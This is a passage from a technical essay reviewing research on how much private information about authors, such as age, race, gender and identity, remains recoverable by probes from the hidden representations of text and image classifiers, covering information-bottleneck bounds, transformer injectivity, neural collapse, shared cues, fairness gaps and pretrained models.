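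$h$ can reveal no more about any nuisance than the amount of information it retains about the input beyond what is needed to predict the label. In the worked example, this limit is $2 - 1 = 1$ bit, and the two units reveal the full bit about $v$. Achille and Soatto also prove that some nuisance always comes close to the limit, and reaches it when the input determines the label. A representation that isn't minimal therefore always reveals something that isn't needed to predict the label, though not necessarily anything private.

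The conditions limit how the bound applies to a real classifier. It covers only attributes that are independent of the label, which excludes an author's age if older people give higher ratings. It assumes exact sufficiency, while a trained encoder usually loses some evidence about the label. The bound is also an upper limit, and often a very high one. An email of a few dozen words typically takes more than a hundred bits to specify. If $h$ retains most of those bits, the bound is far too loose to rule out the vector revealing the author's age band, gender and home town.

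Some researchers have argued that ordinary training moves towards minimality anyway. In 2017, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that small networks first gained information about the label and then, in a longer second phase, lost information about the input. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) reviews the later work, in which one group found no such compression phase in networks with ReLU units, another found that it could occur in them, and a subsequent survey concluded that the results depend heavily on how researchers estimate mutual information.

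Achille and Soatto give a different reason to expect compression. They argue that stochastic gradient descent tends to limit the information that the weights hold about the training data, and that this in turn limits $I(h; x)$. Their proof treats the weights as noisy, with random fluctuations that blur the representation. A finished classifier normally runs with constant weights, so an observer may receive details that would be lost if the weights were noisy, as the proof assumes. The same applies to dropout, a form of regularisation that randomly switches off units during training but normally leaves them all on afterwards.

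### Hidden states that determine the text

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that decoder-only transformers, the design behind most chatbots, are almost surely injective, meaning that two different texts produce different vectors at the last token. When this holds, the hidden layers lose no information about the text.

Nikolaou and colleagues start from the squared distance between the vectors of any two texts. This distance is a real-analytic function of the network's weights, a kind of smooth function that is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, as a curve has no area. They construct one setting of the weights that gives the two texts different vectors, which rules out the first possibility. Weights drawn at random therefore have zero probability of giving both texts the same vector. Since the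 number of texts up to a given length is finite, the same holds for all pairs at once. They also show that a step of gradient descent can stretch and bend the space of weights but can't collapse a region with volume into a set with none, so training does not give two texts the same vector either.

The theorem has several conditions:

- The vocabulary and the maximum length of the text are finite.
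- The network's components are real-analytic. This includes smooth activation functions such as tanh and GELU but not ReLU.
- The initial weights come from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian.
- Training consists of a finite number of gradient steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

The theorem ignores the rounding that real computers do, so Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions. They compared the vectors of 100,000 texts, about 5 billion pairs, and found none in any of the models they tested, even after rounding the weights of several models to four bits. Rounding the hidden values is a greater threat to injectivity because it can merge distinct vectors. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) found no collisions after rounding the hidden values to eight bits, but found a few at four bits.

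The theorem does not cover the classifiers in the original experiments. Coavoux and colleagues used an LSTM, and Song and Shmatikov used convolutional networks. The argument may well extend to LSTMs, whose standard components are also smooth. But the usual convolutional text classifier keeps only the largest value each filter produces, which is not a smooth operation.

When the map from email to vector is injective, the vector has exactly as much mutual information with the author's age as the email does, so training on a label can't have removed any of it. But this is true even of a vector that would be useless to any realistic observer. In the worked example, the first unit equals 4.997 or 4.981 when $u$ is $+1$, and $-4.981$ or $-4.997$ when $u$ is $-1$. Because these four values are different, the unit determines $v$, although training has almost eliminated $v$'s effect on it. A linear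 probe on that unit can get at most three of the four cases right, and rounding to one decimal place leaves only 5.0 and $-5.0$, so the usable information about $v$ is much smaller than the mutual information.

Vectors can also determine a text without making it easy to recover. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SipIt, recovered every token of 100 texts from the hidden values of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. It needs the vector at every position. The vector at the first position depends only on the first token, so the algorithm tries tokens until one reproduces that vector, then moves on to the second position. For a 20-token text and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this takes at most a million trials. A text classifier usually exposes only one vector for the whole text, and an observer who had to test complete texts against it would face about $10^{94}$ candidates. Nikolaou and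 colleagues leave efficient recovery from the last vector alone to future work.

Even with a vector for every position, text recovery depends on how much computation the search uses. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) used a different search method, which recovered 66.9% of ten-token texts exactly from GPT-2's last layer. With twice as many optimisation steps per token and five times as many candidate tokens to check, it recovered 97.5% of a similar sample, although the information in the vectors was the same.

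Someone who wants to know the author's age band doesn't need the exact text, so the difficulty of reconstructing it is little protection. Privacy depends on whether a probe can find the hints about age. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) calls stored hidden values a "functionally lossless copy" of the input, but notes that it is still an open question how the recoverable signal relates to the directions the model uses for prediction.

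### Narrow layers and neural collapse

Some features of networks do discard information in practice, most obviously limited width. A linear layer that turns 1,000 numbers into 128 loses at least 872 directions of its input, and training on the label affects which ones. Spiridonov and colleagues measured how well a linear decoder could reconstruct the input of each layer in nine image classifiers from that layer's output. The best predictor of reconstruction quality was how tightly the layer compressed its input, counting only the directions in which the input varied. Layers without a real bottleneck allowed almost perfect reconstruction at any depth. Every text encoder that ends in one short vector has some bottleneck, but an attribute with two values takes up very little room.

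Neural collapse is a more drastic possibility. Vardan Papyan and colleagues discovered in 2020 that if an image classifier goes on training after it has stopped making mistakes on its training data, the last-layer vectors of all examples with the same label draw together around their average. The averages themselves spread out until they are equally far apart, as *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) explains. Researchers measure the first effect with

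$$\mathrm{NC}_1 = \frac{1}{K}\operatorname{tr}\left(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right),$$

where $\Sigma_W$ describes the variation within labels, $\Sigma_B$ describes the variation between the label averages, and $\dagger$ marks a generalised inverse. Complete collapse means $\mathrm{NC}_1 = 0$. The hidden representation could then take only $K$ values, one per label, and a probe would learn nothing from the vector that it couldn't learn from the predicted label.

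Practical networks typically do not fully reach this state. According to *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022), one reason is that the deepest layers can't arbitrarily rearrange what they receive from earlier layers. The variation that remains can be informative, as Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) showed in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* They merged ten image classes in pairs, so that airplanes and dogs, for example, shared a label. A network trained on the five merged labels showed the usual signs of collapse, but its vectors still formed two small clusters within each label. A clustering method separated these clusters without access to the original labels, and a linear classifier trained on the resulting groups identified the original ten classes in new images with over 93% accuracy. The clusters were still visible after 1,000 passes through the training data.

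The distinction between airplanes and dogs corresponds to the private attribute here, since the network did not need it once the two shared a label. The clusters revealed this distinction without any labelled examples, which the probes in the text experiments needed. But the difference between a 30-year-old's review and a 50-year-old's is much subtler than the visual difference between airplanes and dogs, and might not survive the same process.

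There is less evidence of collapse in text classifiers. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, trained BERT to detect toxic comments and to judge how pairs of sentences relate. They found no strong sign of collapse, even when they trained for more than three times the usual number of steps. However, their vectors for the toxic comments had 168,960 entries, which is 220 times the 768 entries in BERT's vector for one token, so they seem to have measured the vectors of all the tokens together. The single vector that BERT's classification head receives could have collapsed further without changing that measurement much.

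Training a language model to predict the next word can prevent collapse. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) proves, for a simplified case with two options, that the vectors within a category must stay spread out if the choice between words of that category depends on the context. Training a sentiment classifier with two labels does not impose this requirement, so the classifier may lose more of the variation if training continues for long enough.

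Collapse during training might not protect new emails. Yang and colleagues note that earlier studies disagree about whether collapse extends beyond the training examples. If it doesn't, the vectors of new emails could remain spread out, and an observer of a spam filter would receive those vectors.

### Irrelevant features before and after training

The worked example predicts that a probe should be able to recover irrelevant features from an untrained network, and that training should weaken some of them without eliminating them. Hermann and Lampinen (2020) tested this in *What shapes feature representations?*, using artificial images in which they controlled every feature. Each image showed a shape with a texture and a colour, and these three features were independent. The researchers trained networks to recognise one feature, then trained linear probes to predict the others from the upper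 layers.

Before training, probes could predict all three features well above chance. A second set of images showed a large letter made up of small copies of another letter. Probes on the last convolutional layer of an untrained network identified both letters more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% for guessing. After training, the feature used as the label became easier to recover, unless probes already predicted it with 100% accuracy. The other features became harder to recover but stayed above chance.

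Training actively suppresses some of the information the label doesn't need, as it did with $b$ in the worked example, but stops well before removing all of it. Surprisingly, when Hermann and Lampinen made one of the other features partly predictive of the label, the network still suppressed it about as much as an unrelated feature, until the correlation became very strong. A classifier that already has a reliable feature to use gains little from a less reliable one.

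How much unneeded information remained also depended on the kind of feature. In another experiment, the input was a list of 32 ones and zeros. The label depended to varying degrees on an easy feature, which a linear layer could compute, and a difficult one, which required combining several entries nonlinearly. Probes on the last hidden layer could recover the easy feature fairly well even when it was useless for predicting the label, but could reliably recover the difficult one only when the network was using it. Individual entries of the list were about 80% recoverable even when they were irrelevant. By analogy, a text classifier's hidden layer should often preserve simple features such as the presence of "lol" or a doctor's name, but is more likely to lose a trait that appears only in complicated combinations of words, unless the label requires it.

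Spiridonov and colleagues more recently compared trained and random weights in full-size image classifiers. They replaced one layer's trained weights with random ones, gave both versions the same input, and measured the share of the input's variance that a linear decoder could reconstruct. Averaged over layers, trained weights preserved less than random ones in 10 of 13 models, but the differences were mostly small. They ranged from a loss of 10.3 percentage points to a gain of 3.9, and in four models they were under one point, which is about the precision of the method. Within the same network, the directions that the trained weights favoured tended to preserve more of the input, but the trained weights also tended to leave more units inactive, which preserved less.

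Both sets of experiments used images or artificial data, and Spiridonov and colleagues measured the input as a whole, not any particular attribute. The results for text are mixed. Training on the label made gender harder to extract in Orgad and colleagues' experiment, but it made Twitter authors slightly easier to identify in Meisenbacher and colleagues' experiment.

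## How predicting the label and revealing the author come to share features

Training can add private information as well as leave it in place. An attribute may correlate with the label in the training data, which makes it useful for prediction. Even without such a correlation, a word that helps predict the label may also reveal something about the author.

### When the attribute predicts the label

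Elazar and Goldberg give the example of a classifier that judges from CVs whether people are suited to management. If past discrimination has left few women among the CVs labelled "suitable", detecting gender lowers the classifier's loss. To simulate this, they skewed their Twitter data so that one group of authors wrote 80% of the tweets with one label and 20% of the tweets with the other. Both groups and both labels were still equally common overall, and they kept the probe's data balanced. All figures in the table are percentages.

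| Label and attribute | Label accuracy: balanced | Label accuracy: skewed | Probe: balanced | Probe: skewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 67.4 | 79.5 | 64.5 | 73.5 |
| Mention, race | 81.2 | 86.0 | 71.5 | 73.8 |
| Mention, gender | 77.5 | 76.8 | 60.1 | 64.0 |
| Mention, age | 74.7 | 77.5 | 59.4 | 59.7 |

The skew had by far the largest effect on the sentiment classifier. Accuracy at recovering race from its vector rose by 9 points, which raises the lower bound on the vector's information about race from 0.06 bit to about 0.17 bit.

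A rough calculation suggests why. A model trained directly on race was right about 83.9% of tweets. If its errors are unrelated to sentiment, someone who guessed the sentiment label of a skewed tweet from that model's answer alone would be right

$$0.839 \times 0.8 + 0.161 \times 0.2 = 70.3\%$$

of the time. The sentiment classifier managed only 67.4% on balanced data, where race was no help. On the skewed data, then, the author's dialect was a slightly better guide to the label than the mood of the tweet. The same calculation gives 60.6% for gender and 58.9% for age, and the mention classifiers could already predict their label much better than that. They had less to gain from detecting the author's group. This fits Hermann and Lampinen's finding that a network with a reliable feature makes little use of a less reliable one.

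The smaller changes in the table are harder to explain. Recovery of gender rose by 3.9 points even though label accuracy fell slightly, and recovery of age barely changed when label accuracy rose by 2.8 points. Some of these differences may be noise, because each figure seems to come from a single training run, and Barrett and colleagues' age probes varied by about 5 points between runs.

The extra information about race lowers the loss on the skewed data, so it falls outside Song and Shmatikov's definition of overlearning. It is unneeded only in that nobody wants a sentiment classifier to depend on dialect, and dialect may not correlate with sentiment in the texts the classifier processes later. Such a correlation can't explain the 64.5% recovery on balanced data.

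Liu, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *The Authors Matter*, examined which words are responsible. They trained one convolutional network to predict the label and another to predict the author's group. For each network they then trained an explainer, which divides a total weight of 1 among the words of a tweet according to how much they contribute to the network's answer. If $P$ and $Q$ are the two sets of weights for the same tweet and $M$ is their average, the Jensen-Shannon divergence

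$$\mathrm{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, M)$$

is zero when both networks give every word the same weight, and grows as the weights diverge. (KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another.) The divergence was large for balanced data and shrank as the data became more skewed. The label classifier had come to rely on words that also identify the author's group. This comparison concerns the words that two separate networks respond to, so it doesn't show what either hidden layer contains.

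### One word that signals both mood and age

The same feature can predict both the label and a private attribute of the writer, even when the two are statistically independent. Suppose a sentiment classifier trains on 1,000 restaurant reviews, half of them positive, and younger and older people each wrote half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones. Some younger reviewers praise the food as "peng", British slang for excellent, while older ones tend to write "great".

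| Reviews | Contain "peng" | Contain "great" | Contain neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, younger author | 100 | 25 | 125 |
| Positive, older author | 25 | 100 | 125 |
| Negative, younger author | 0 | 0 | 250 |
| Negative, older author | 0 | 0 | 250 |

If these two words are the only clues, a classifier that recognises only "great" can't get its average loss below 0.86 bit per review. If it also learns that "peng" is praise, the loss can fall to 0.69 bit. So training favours an encoder that responds to "peng", and younger people wrote 80% of the reviews that contain it. A probe that can tell the two words apart can predict "younger" for "peng" and "older" for "great", and guess for the rest. It will be right 57.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a guess based only on the label.

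The author's age doesn't help this classifier predict the label, because it adds no information beyond which of the two words, if either, the review contains. The words can still reveal the author's age even when the data is balanced, because balancing equalises the age groups within each label but not among the people who use a particular word.

The encoder has to respond to both "peng" and "great" to predict the label, but it doesn't have to distinguish them. A single number for "contains praise" would predict the label just as well and reveal nothing about age, because 125 younger and 125 older reviewers used one of the two words. The shared cue therefore doesn't explain why the network distinguishes the two words, but the distinction can persist because ordinary training doesn't penalise it.

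Real words also differ in how strongly they indicate the label. If "peng" were better evidence of a happy customer than "great", the classifier would give reviews containing "peng" a higher probability of being positive, and even someone who saw only the probability would learn a little about the reviewer's age.

Elazar and Goldberg's probes consistently predicted the correct race label for some tweets, and one of these, "Ahhhhh so much homework.", looks like an example of a shared cue. The probes associated the tweet with Standard American English, and the drawn-out "Ahhhhh" also signals the writer's mood. The cues in "My momma Bestfrand died" seem easier to separate. "Died" carries most of the sentiment and "Bestfrand" most of the dialect, so an encoder could discard one and keep the other. These examples are only illustrations, since the experiment did not isolate the effect of single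 words.

Shared cues can also arise outside text. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* that a medical classifier's representation could contain only features relevant to the diagnosis and still reveal a patient's demographic group, if symptoms differ between groups.

### Evidence from face classifiers

Song and Shmatikov looked for shared features by comparing the layers of different networks, but they used photographs of faces, not text. The UTKFace collection had over 23,000 faces labelled by gender and race, and FaceScrub had 74,000 pictures of 500 people. Classifiers trained on these collections to predict gender also revealed race and identity. On UTKFace, a probe predicted race correctly for 62.2% of test images, against a majority baseline of 42.5%. On FaceScrub, a probe identified the right person in 33.7% of images,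 against a baseline of 1.4%. Knowing the person's gender could at most double that baseline, to 2.8%.

For each collection, they trained one network to predict gender and another to predict race or identity. They compared the layers using linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). If each row of the matrix $X$ holds one network's values for an image, and the same row of $Y$ holds the other network's values, both with their averages subtracted, then

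$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert X^{\top}Y \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X \rVert_F \,\lVert Y^{\top}Y \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is 1 when the two layers arrange the images in the same way, apart from rotation and overall scale.

The lower layers of the paired networks were very similar from very early in training. The gender network's lower layers had little in common with the other network's upper layers, and vice versa. One would expect this if both tasks begin with the same simple visual features and use them differently later.

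On FaceScrub, the upper layers were similar too, which Song and Shmatikov found interesting. This is less surprising given that each person in the collection has one gender, so a network that can identify the person has also separated the men from the women. The similar lower layers are not conclusive either, because two networks that process the same photographs might have similar lower layers even with random weights. Comparing two untrained networks would show how much of the similarity comes from training.

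Another experiment rules out correlation more directly. Song and Shmatikov trained gender classifiers on UTKFace images of a single race, then tried to recover race from the classifiers' vectors for images of four races.

| Race in the gender classifier's training data | Accuracy of recovering race |
|---|---|
| White only | 61.95% |
| Black only | 61.99% |
| Asian only | 60.85% |
| Indian only | 60.81% |
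| All races | 62.18% |
| Majority baseline | 42.52% |

Restricting the training data to one of the four races made almost no difference to how much the encoder leaked about race, even though race can't correlate with gender in such data. The attacker does need labelled examples of all four races to train the probe.

It is still unclear whether the gender classifiers learned features that also indicate race or only preserved information already in the photograph. An image's colours roughly predict the race label, and an untrained network might preserve them. Song and Shmatikov did not test an untrained network, either in this experiment or in those with text classifiers.

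### The complexity conjecture

Song and Shmatikov conjecture that a classifier trained only to separate men from women learns features general enough to identify individuals, rather than simpler ones, partly because its training data are varied. They cite theoretical work in which large networks find simple solutions when each label covers only a few distinct kinds of example. A label that covers hundreds of different people would require a more complex solution, whose features would also be useful for other purposes.

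The evidence is a comparison of two gender classifiers trained with the same settings and number of images, one on the faces of 50 people and the other on the faces of 500. Partway through training, the layers of the 500-person network had moved further from their random starting point than those of the 50-person network.

This fits the conjecture but doesn't test its main claim. Distance from the starting point measures how much a representation has changed, not how much it reveals about identity. The gender task may have been harder with 500 people and required larger changes. A better test would probe both networks on photographs of people new to both. Song and Shmatikov ran this analysis only on faces. If the conjecture also held for text, a sentiment classifier trained on reviews by a million people would reveal more about new authors than one trained on the same number of reviews by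 a hundred people.

### Testing whether a classifier uses what it encodes

The classifier in the earlier two-number example encodes the private attribute $v$ but hardly uses it. When $u$ is $+1$, changing $v$ only moves the probability of the correct label between 99.32% and 99.33%.

Altering the hidden representation gives a measure of use. If $\tilde{h}$ is the vector after someone has removed or changed the attribute, and $C$ is the part of the classifier that turns the vector into a probability, the average effect is

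$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\,C(h) - C(\tilde{h})\,\bigr|.$$

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) proposed a test of this kind in *Amnesic Probing*. The researcher removes a property from the representation and measures how the model's behaviour changes. One way to remove a property is to train a linear probe to predict it, delete the direction the probe relies on from every vector, and repeat until new probes do no better than the baseline. In one experiment, they removed part-of-speech information just before the layer that predicts words. Across the linguistic properties they examined, how well a probe could recover a property did not correlate with how much the model depended on it. They did not study facts about authors.

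Shared cues make these tests harder to interpret. Suppose the restaurant classifier's encoder produces one number for "peng" and another for "great". The difference between the two numbers indicates age and their sum indicates sentiment, so a researcher can delete the difference without affecting the predicted label. If the encoder has learned only "peng", a single number indicates both. Deleting it to remove information about age also removes evidence of praise, so the predictions change even though the classifier never used age as such. Predictions may also stay the same when the classifier does use age, because a method that removes only what a linear probe can detect may leave other information about age for the final layers to use.

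*Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations* (2024) describes a method that replaces the attribute instead of deleting it. It estimates the vector the text would have had if the attribute had been different, so a researcher can check whether the prediction changes. This matches a well-known definition of fairness, under which a classifier should treat a person as it would treat someone from another group who is otherwise the same. Working on the vector avoids rewriting every detail of the text that correlates with the attribute. But the estimate depends on assumptions about how the representation stores the attribute, particularly that it does so linearly.

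### Evidence from the predictions themselves

Researchers can also tell from a classifier's errors, without examining its hidden layer, that it uses clues about the author. Liu, Jin and colleagues trained convolutional networks on Elazar and Goldberg's tweet data and a separate hate speech data set, both with the same 80/20 skew. The table gives the percentages of false positives and false negatives on test tweets. "Favoured" means the group with more positive examples in training.

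| Label and attribute | False positives: favoured group | False positives: other group | False negatives: favoured group | False negatives: other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 47.0 | 23.4 | 21.3 | 62.8 |
| Mention, race | 48.7 | 16.0 | 17.3 | 34.9 |
| Mention, gender | 23.9 | 12.3 | 13.1 | 23.0 |
| Mention, age | 24.9 | 9.9 | 16.5 | 26.4 |
| Hate speech, race | 80.3 | 1.8 | 12.1 | 49.4 |

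In every row, the network was more likely to predict the positive label for the favoured group. The published rates imply that both groups had equal numbers of positive and negative test tweets, so a real difference in the test data does not explain this. The network had learned to treat signs of the author's group as evidence for the label.

Relying on the correlation helps only as long as it lasts. The sentiment network correctly classified 61.4% of the balanced test tweets. With the same error rates, it would have correctly classified 71.2% of tweets with the original skew. A developer who tested the network only on skewed data would have overestimated how well it detects sentiment.

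Liu, Jin and colleagues also illustrate the effect with a cheerful message about visiting a friend's new home. Their network correctly classified the message as positive when it contained "Yes" and "going", but as negative when "Yup" and "goin" replaced those words, although the meaning was the same.

When they trained on balanced data, the two groups received positive predictions at similar rates. Yet Elazar and Goldberg's probe recovered race from a sentiment classifier trained on balanced tweets from the same corpus. The two studies used different kinds of network, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a text classifier can encode dialect without much overall effect on its predictions. Dialect could still affect predictions for individual tweets, since making some more positive and others more negative might leave the group averages unchanged.

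Shen, Han and colleagues (2022) noted in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?* that nobody had systematically studied how information about authors in a text model's representations relates to unequal performance between groups. Recent studies of medical images have measured both.

In September 2026, Parikh and colleagues reported that adversarial training largely failed to hide the patient's sex in networks that diagnose conditions from chest X-rays. In a network that detects fluid in the lungs, a probe could still recover sex with an AUC of 0.95. Yet the rates of positive diagnoses for men and women differed by only 6.9 percentage points, and their error rates differed by 3.3 points. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the gaps were also small and sex was still highly recoverable.

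Small gaps are therefore poor evidence that a hidden layer lacks demographic information, and weaker evidence than they seem that the classifier doesn't use it. Parikh and colleagues note that a gap can shrink simply because the threshold for a positive diagnosis is so extreme that nearly everyone receives the same result.

Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, found that two attributes in the same vectors can differ in how much they affect a classifier's errors. They trained small classifiers on X-ray vectors from pretrained encoders and measured how often the classifiers labeled ill patients in each group as healthy. Probes recovered sex with an AUC of 0.89 to 1.00, depending on the encoder, but the classifiers missed disease at nearly the same rate in both sexes. Age was harder to recover, at 0.78 to 0.90, yet with one encoder the classifiers missed disease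 more often in patients under 40 than in the largest age group, by 16.7 percentage points. Removing the demographic information that a linear probe could detect cut this gap to 5.4 points, and with another encoder it cut the gap from 13.6 to 10.1 points.

The attribute that was easiest to recover thus had the least visible effect on the errors. The gap shrank after removal, which suggests that the classifiers had been using information about age. But Askari and Golnari removed sex, race and age together, and diagnostic performance fell slightly, so they may also have removed medical features that vary with age.

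In Parikh and colleagues' networks that were not designed to hide sex, a probe could distinguish men from women who had the same diagnostic label. Its AUC was 0.978 when it used the hidden representation, but only about 0.61 when it used the final score. A hospital that shared only the scores would reveal far less about its patients' sex than one that shared the hidden representations, even if both ran the same network.

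## What pretrained language models bring with them

Most current text classifiers start from a model pretrained on millions or billions of words. A probe on the finished classifier may therefore recover private information that the model already held before fine-tuning on labelled examples. Running the same probe before and after fine-tuning shows how much was already there. When researchers did this for author identity, the probe scored higher before fine-tuning than after in two of three tests, and nearly as high in the third.

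### Authors in a hate speech detector

Meisenbacher and colleagues published that comparison in August 2026. They fine-tuned BERT to detect hate speech in about 22,000 Reddit comments and, separately, in 9,523 tweets. From each collection, they picked the most frequent authors and held back 20% of those authors' texts for testing. The detectors worked well, with F1 scores between 0.86 and 0.91.

The probe was a linear model, a logistic regression, that predicted the author from a fixed list using the 768 numbers that the classification head uses. The researchers trained it on texts by the frequent authors and tested it on texts by the same authors that had been held back. They then did the same with the original BERT.

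| Authors on the list | Majority baseline | Probe before fine-tuning | Probe after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 on Reddit | 8.2% | 40.7% | 39.8% |
| 50 on Reddit | 4.5% | 25.4% | 21.7% |
| 10 on Twitter | 53.1% | 84.0% | 88.2% |

Most of the information that the hate speech detectors leaked about authors was already in the original BERT. On Reddit, the original BERT leaked as much as the detectors or slightly more. On Twitter, it accounted for 30.9 of the detector's 35.1 points above the majority baseline, or 88%. Meisenbacher and colleagues fairly warn that hate speech detectors "may inadvertently serve as profiling tools", but the warning also applies to the original BERT.

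The Reddit changes are too small to interpret with confidence. The 25-author test had only 231 comments, so the fall from 40.7% to 39.8% is a difference of two comments. In the 50-author test, the fall was 13 comments out of 359, which could also be chance. The rise on Twitter, about 58 tweets out of nearly 1,360, is too large to be explained by the choice of test tweets, although another training run might have given a different figure.

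The term "inherited" needs two qualifications here. First, the fine-tuning was brief. One pass through 22,000 comments in batches of 64 is only about 340 updates, and the Twitter detector had about 380, so longer training might have changed the vectors more. Second, the comparison can't separate what BERT learned in pretraining from what a network with random weights would preserve from the words of a comment.

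### Small sets of known authors

The Twitter score probably rose because authorship was related to the label. Meisenbacher and colleagues calculated $\eta^2$, the share of the variation in a detector's confidence that depends on who wrote the text. It was 0.61 on Twitter and 0.22 in both Reddit tests. Some of this is bound to be chance. With $k$ authors and $n$ texts, $\eta^2$ averages

$$\frac{k-1}{n-1}$$

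even when authorship makes no difference, which is 0.10 for the 25 Reddit authors, 0.14 for the 50, and less than 0.01 for the ten on Twitter. So the link was fairly weak on Reddit and strong on Twitter, presumably because some of the ten posted far more hateful tweets than others. Recognising them would then help the detector, and knowing whether a tweet is hateful would help a probe guess its author. The extra 4.3 points are better evidence of learning a correlated attribute than of incidental learning.

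The Twitter data is also split very unevenly among its authors. Three people wrote 3,626, 2,040 and 929 of the 6,792 tweets, and the other seven wrote 197 between them. A probe that correctly labeled every tweet by the two most prolific authors and never predicted anyone else would score 83.4%, almost exactly the score for the original BERT. Overall accuracy is therefore nearly useless for judging how exposed the other seven are.

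The Reddit list is more balanced, with between 32 and 100 comments from each of the 25 authors. Doubling the list to 50 people cut the original BERT's score from 40.7% to 25.4%, but the probe still did at least five times as well as the majority baseline. Two short lists are not enough to predict what would happen on a site with a million users. The comments came from about 5,000 conversations, so the training and test data probably included comments by the same person in the same argument, and a probe could have recognised the argument instead of the person.

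Meisenbacher and colleagues also looked for signs that the detectors use authorship. They measured how often each author's harmless texts were wrongly flagged as hate speech, and treated a wide spread between authors as a sign that a detector had become tuned to writing style. Among the 25 Reddit authors, the average rate was 7.7%, with a standard deviation of 10.8 percentage points. But each author had only about six harmless comments in the test. If the detector had treated everyone identically, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of

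$$\sqrt{\frac{0.077 \times 0.923}{6.3}} \approx 0.106,$$

or 10.6 points. The spread was larger for the 50 Reddit authors (15.6 points) and the ten Twitter authors (20.8 points), but most of them had about as few test texts. These error rates are weak evidence that the detectors treat individual authors differently.

### What pretrained word vectors contribute

An experiment by Ravichander and colleagues does more to separate the effects of pretraining from those of training on the label, though it concerns grammar instead of private facts. They made tense useless for judging whether one sentence follows from another. They also tested whether the main verb's subject and object are singular or plural.

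To make each property useless to the classifier, they kept only the sentence pairs that shared one value of it, such as the past tense. This left 69,652 of 392,702 training pairs for tense, 102,452 for the number of the subject and 43,178 for the number of the object. As with tense, probes recovered the other two properties about as well from these classifiers as from classifiers trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. Probes recovered the number of the subject 78.8% of the time when it was useless and 79.5% when it was not. For the number of the object, the figures were 75.5% and 76.1%.

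The control was imperfect because the researchers sorted the sentences with an automatic method that agreed with the reference labels for tense only 89% of the time. Some present-tense sentences were probably missed, but it is hard to see how so few could explain such similar scores.

A better explanation is that the classifiers started with much of this information. They used GloVe word vectors, which represent each word as 300 numbers derived beforehand from general text. Ravichander and colleagues retrained the classifiers with random starting vectors. The table gives the probe's accuracy for one type of encoder, an LSTM that processes the sentence in both directions and averages the results. Guessing would score 50%.

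| Property | Pretrained word vectors | Random word vectors | Random word vectors, property useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.5% | 61.4% | 63.1% |
| Number of the subject | 76.5% | 67.7% | 69.1% |
| Number of the object | 72.3% | 63.9% | 63.8% |

With random vectors instead of pretrained ones, the probe's margin over guessing fell by about two thirds for tense and by a little over a third for the other two properties. Accuracy on the main task also fell, from 70.1% to 63.3%, so the classifier was worse overall. The probe still beat guessing by 13 to 19 points on properties the classifier could not have needed to predict the label.

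The size of the drop for tense may be partly due to how the researchers built the test. They kept the words most closely tied to a property from appearing in both the probe's training and test sentences. A probe trained on "walked" would therefore have to recognise "sang" as past tense without having seen it in training. Pretrained vectors make this possible because words that appear in similar contexts have similar vectors.

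Pretraining may also reduce the number of labelled examples an observer needs to infer private information, even if the original text contained the same clues. If a pretrained model gives "lol" and "lmao" similar vectors, an observer whose labelled examples contain "lol" but not "lmao" could still make a good guess about the age of someone who writes "lmao".

### When fine-tuning reduces the information

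Brief fine-tuning removed little of the information about authorship in BERT, but other experiments found clearer reductions. In *SocioProbe*, Lauscher, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) probed RoBERTa-large for the gender and age of people who had written reviews and social media posts. They compared the original model with versions that other developers had fine-tuned for six tasks. None of the six made gender or age easier to recover. Some made little difference, while others, including sentiment analysis, made recovery harder on some of the texts. This reduction was mostly in the last five to ten of the model's 24 layers.

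These models had been fine-tuned on other texts, so they had no opportunity to learn about the reviewers and posters in the test. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own users' messages gives the model a chance to learn about those users, as in the Twitter experiment.

The largest reductions concern the gender of a person described in a text. In *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) fine-tuned three pretrained models to predict people's occupations, using a collection of 396,347 short biographies. They measured how far the models' vectors compress a list of the people's genders. Before fine-tuning, gender was easiest to extract from the final layer, where compression for the standard BERT was 23.47. Fine-tuning substantially reduced compression in all three models, particularly in the final layers, often to below the level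 for a network that started from random weights and had the same fine-tuning.

This agrees with Orgad and colleagues' earlier result for RoBERTa, in which compression fell from 10.12 to 4.12. But a large fall in compression can leave gender easy to recover. Listing the genders without the vectors takes 1 bit per person. Compression of 4.12 means that it takes $1/4.12 \approx 0.24$ bit with the vectors, which is therefore an upper limit on the remaining uncertainty. For an attribute with two values, the best possible error rate is at most half the remaining uncertainty in bits:

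$$e \leq \tfrac{1}{2} H(s \mid h) \leq \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.24 = 0.12.$$

An observer with a good enough probe could still get the gender right for at least 88% of the biographies.

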